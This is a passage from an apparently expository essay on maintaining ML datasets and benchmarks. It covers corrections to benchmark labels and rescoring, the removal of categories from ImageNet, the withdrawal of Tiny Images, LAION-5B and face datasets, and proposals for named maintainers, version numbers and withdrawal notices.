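The order stayed the same, except that a tie for fourth place was broken. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points and moved from third place to first. It gained about 10 points overall, which implies that these questions make up roughly a quarter of the set.

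Zhai and colleagues all work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. This is a conflict of interest, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Qwen3-Max gained less than four of the six other models did.

Some corrections are debatable. One question in the dataset is how often a language model should accept draft text from an identical model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the two calculations run differently on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory, but an engineer might defend the original. They publish notes on their changes, so a user who disagrees can find the decision and reverse it.

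### Rescoring old answers

Some corrections to a benchmark only require rescoring the models' saved answers, while others require new answers. Xiao and Cai (2026) draw this distinction in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules to particular cases.

In one of the benchmarks, models work out tax returns. One instruction is to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that produced the reference answers skipped this step. In one case it carried −$1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

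Another benchmark had sound labels but a faulty scoring program. It deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Xiao and Cai corrected both benchmarks and rescored the same saved answers:

| Model | Tax returns, original (of 300) | Tax returns, corrected | Tax amounts, original (of 96) | Tax amounts, corrected |
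|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 8 | 88 |

After the correction, the models kept their order on the tax returns, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four. On the other benchmark, Luna fell from first to last. The original scores there were useless, though the corrected ones are still too close to show which model is better.

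Rescoring works only if the original questions included the necessary information. Some tax questions left out the table of rates needed to answer them. Adding the table changes the question, so earlier answers are no longer valid.

Other faults have no clear correction. The PolicyGuardBench test set, whose labels record whether an action broke a policy, contains 60 groups of identical cases with conflicting labels, and nothing in the cases shows which labels are wrong. A model that always gives the same answer to the same case must disagree with at least 61 of these labels.

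Even a careful review can miss faults. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to check ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its makers and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. They found 12 more faults, all of which the makers confirmed. In one, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. Readers may take a name such as "Verified" to mean that the checking is finished, so a version number better allows for later corrections.

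### Removing people from ImageNet

In the 2021 version of the full database, ImageNet's makers removed 2,674 categories for people, 1,593 of them as potentially offensive and 1,081 as too hard to picture. They also removed more than a million images, but Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from the deleted categories remained because they also had another label. Some of the surviving labels were harmless, such as "singer" for pictures once labelled "songstress", but some pictures from "cover girl" remained under "G-string". Anyone who removes a category because of its pictures therefore has to search for those pictures under other labels too.

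For the smaller competition benchmark, the makers protected people's privacy by altering images instead of removing them. They found 562,626 faces in its 1.4 million images and released a version with the faces obscured. Models were only marginally less accurate on this version.

Neither change reached people who were using other copies. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models, all trained on versions of the full database, in a popular online library:

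| Version used in training | Models |
|---|---|
| Official 2011 version | 24 |
| Google's internal version | 32 |
| Microsoft's internal version | 6 |
| A reduced version from other researchers | 2 |
| Official 2021 version | 1 |

Most of these models are older than the 2021 version, so their developers could not have used it. Of the 20 that came later, only one used it. ImageNet's website no longer offers the 2011 version, although other sites do. A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "trained on ImageNet" whether the training data included the deleted categories.

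### Withdrawing Tiny Images and LAION-5B

Tiny Images was a collection of 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically using nouns from WordNet, the word catalogue behind ImageNet, and some of those nouns were slurs. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recommends removing offensive categories, or replacing the pictures in a category with new ones of people who have agreed to take part and been paid.

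The makers instead withdrew the whole dataset in 2020. In a statement reproduced by the technology news site TNW (2020), they explained that the images were too numerous and too small for a manual check to guarantee the removal of everything offensive. They asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

Part of Tiny Images is still in everyday use, because the makers of CIFAR-10 took their images from it and relabelled them. The team that rebuilt CIFAR-10's test set in 2019 took new images from the same collection. Another team could not repeat that work today without an unofficial copy of Tiny Images.

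LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images, went offline in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who downloaded the images might have broken the law, so a warning would not have been enough. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, checked it against lists from child-protection organisations and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

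LAION-5B contains links to images, not the images themselves. Some dataset creators told Orr and Crawford that they had to publish links so that people could still take their own pictures down. If a website deletes a picture, people can no longer download it through the dataset. But two teams that download the images in different years will have different sets, which makes their results harder to compare. Deleting a picture or cleaning the list of links also doesn't affect images that people have already saved or models they have already trained.

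### Face datasets after withdrawal

The best evidence on what happens after a withdrawal comes from two datasets that went offline in 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. It was supposed to contain celebrities, but it also included people who needed an online presence for their work. DukeMTMC came from video that eight surveillance cameras recorded on Duke University's campus in 2014, without the consent of the people filmed.

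Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, read nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets, a third face dataset called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from them. They also looked for copies that were still available:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original dataset | Available on two sites | No copy found |
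| Derived datasets with original images | 5 available | 2 available |
| Online projects offering trained models | 20 available | None found |
| Official web page | Filler text | Doesn't load |
| Makers' explanation | "The research challenge is over", in reply to a journalist | An apology for breaking research rules, but not through official channels |

The sample covered about a fifth of the relevant papers, which suggests roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. Both figures are probably too low, because the team could not find every derived dataset and did not count use outside published research. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers reported at least 135 papers that had used DukeMTMC's data since its withdrawal.

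*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects using MS-Celeb-1M on GitHub in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had identified earlier. The fall may partly reflect different methods, because the 2023 study searched for the dataset's name, while Peng and colleagues searched for types of model commonly trained on the data.

Licences didn't restrict the use of trained models much either. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 projects offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. It's legally unclear whether a dataset's restrictions apply to a model trained on it. A company that would hesitate to train on MS-Celeb-1M can instead download a model already trained on it.

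Some continued use of a withdrawn dataset may be worthwhile. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, researchers have used MS-Celeb-1M to build new datasets for studying fairness. Crawford and Paglen worry that if a dataset disappears completely, nobody can examine what went into the systems trained on it. A sensible compromise is to end public downloads but keep a copy for approved researchers, though this would not satisfy people who never agreed to be in the dataset and want every copy deleted.

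### Who should maintain a dataset

Researchers have proposed several duties that would make corrections and withdrawals more effective:

- *A named maintainer.* Users need someone to tell about faults, and that person needs the authority to act. Hutchinson and colleagues' maintenance plan also names a funder.
- *Version numbers and permanent identifiers.* Peng and colleagues checked 38 datasets and found that none had a permanent identifier. They could not work out which dataset a paper meant in 42 of 446 citations.
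- *A change log.* It should list each changed item, the old and new values, and the reason.
- *A clear withdrawal notice.* It should explain the reason, ask people to stop using the data, and state whether the request covers derived datasets and trained models. The licence and documentation should stay online.

A dataset's documentation should stay available after the data is withdrawn. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited redistribution, but it disappeared with the website, so someone who finds a copy of the dataset today may not know about the restriction.

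The main objection is that academic creators have neither the money nor the power to do all this. Creators told Peng and colleagues that their work is already undervalued and that extra duties could discourage it further. An independent organisation could take over, but the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that such an organisation would struggle to find funding, and that academia gives more recognition to record-breaking results than to maintenance. At Common Crawl, the web archive behind many language datasets, only one person had the technical skills to collect and prepare the data, and that person told Orr and Crawford there was "no practical way to enforce our terms of use".

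This is a strong objection to asking creators to vet every user or track down copies, but a much weaker one to version numbers and withdrawal notices, which take little effort. On tracking copies, Paullada and colleagues also note that derived datasets circulate beyond the original creators' control. The statement about Tiny Images was only a few paragraphs long but was clearer than anything MS-Celeb-1M's makers published.

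Conferences and hosting sites can discourage the use of withdrawn datasets in ways that creators can't. Peng and colleagues suggest that conferences require authors to name their datasets, justify using them and check whether the creators have withdrawn them. Hosting sites could display a dataset's status beside every copy, as Luccioni and Crawford propose for versions of ImageNet. These measures would probably reduce the use of withdrawn datasets in published research, but would have little effect on companies that train models privately and never submit a paper.
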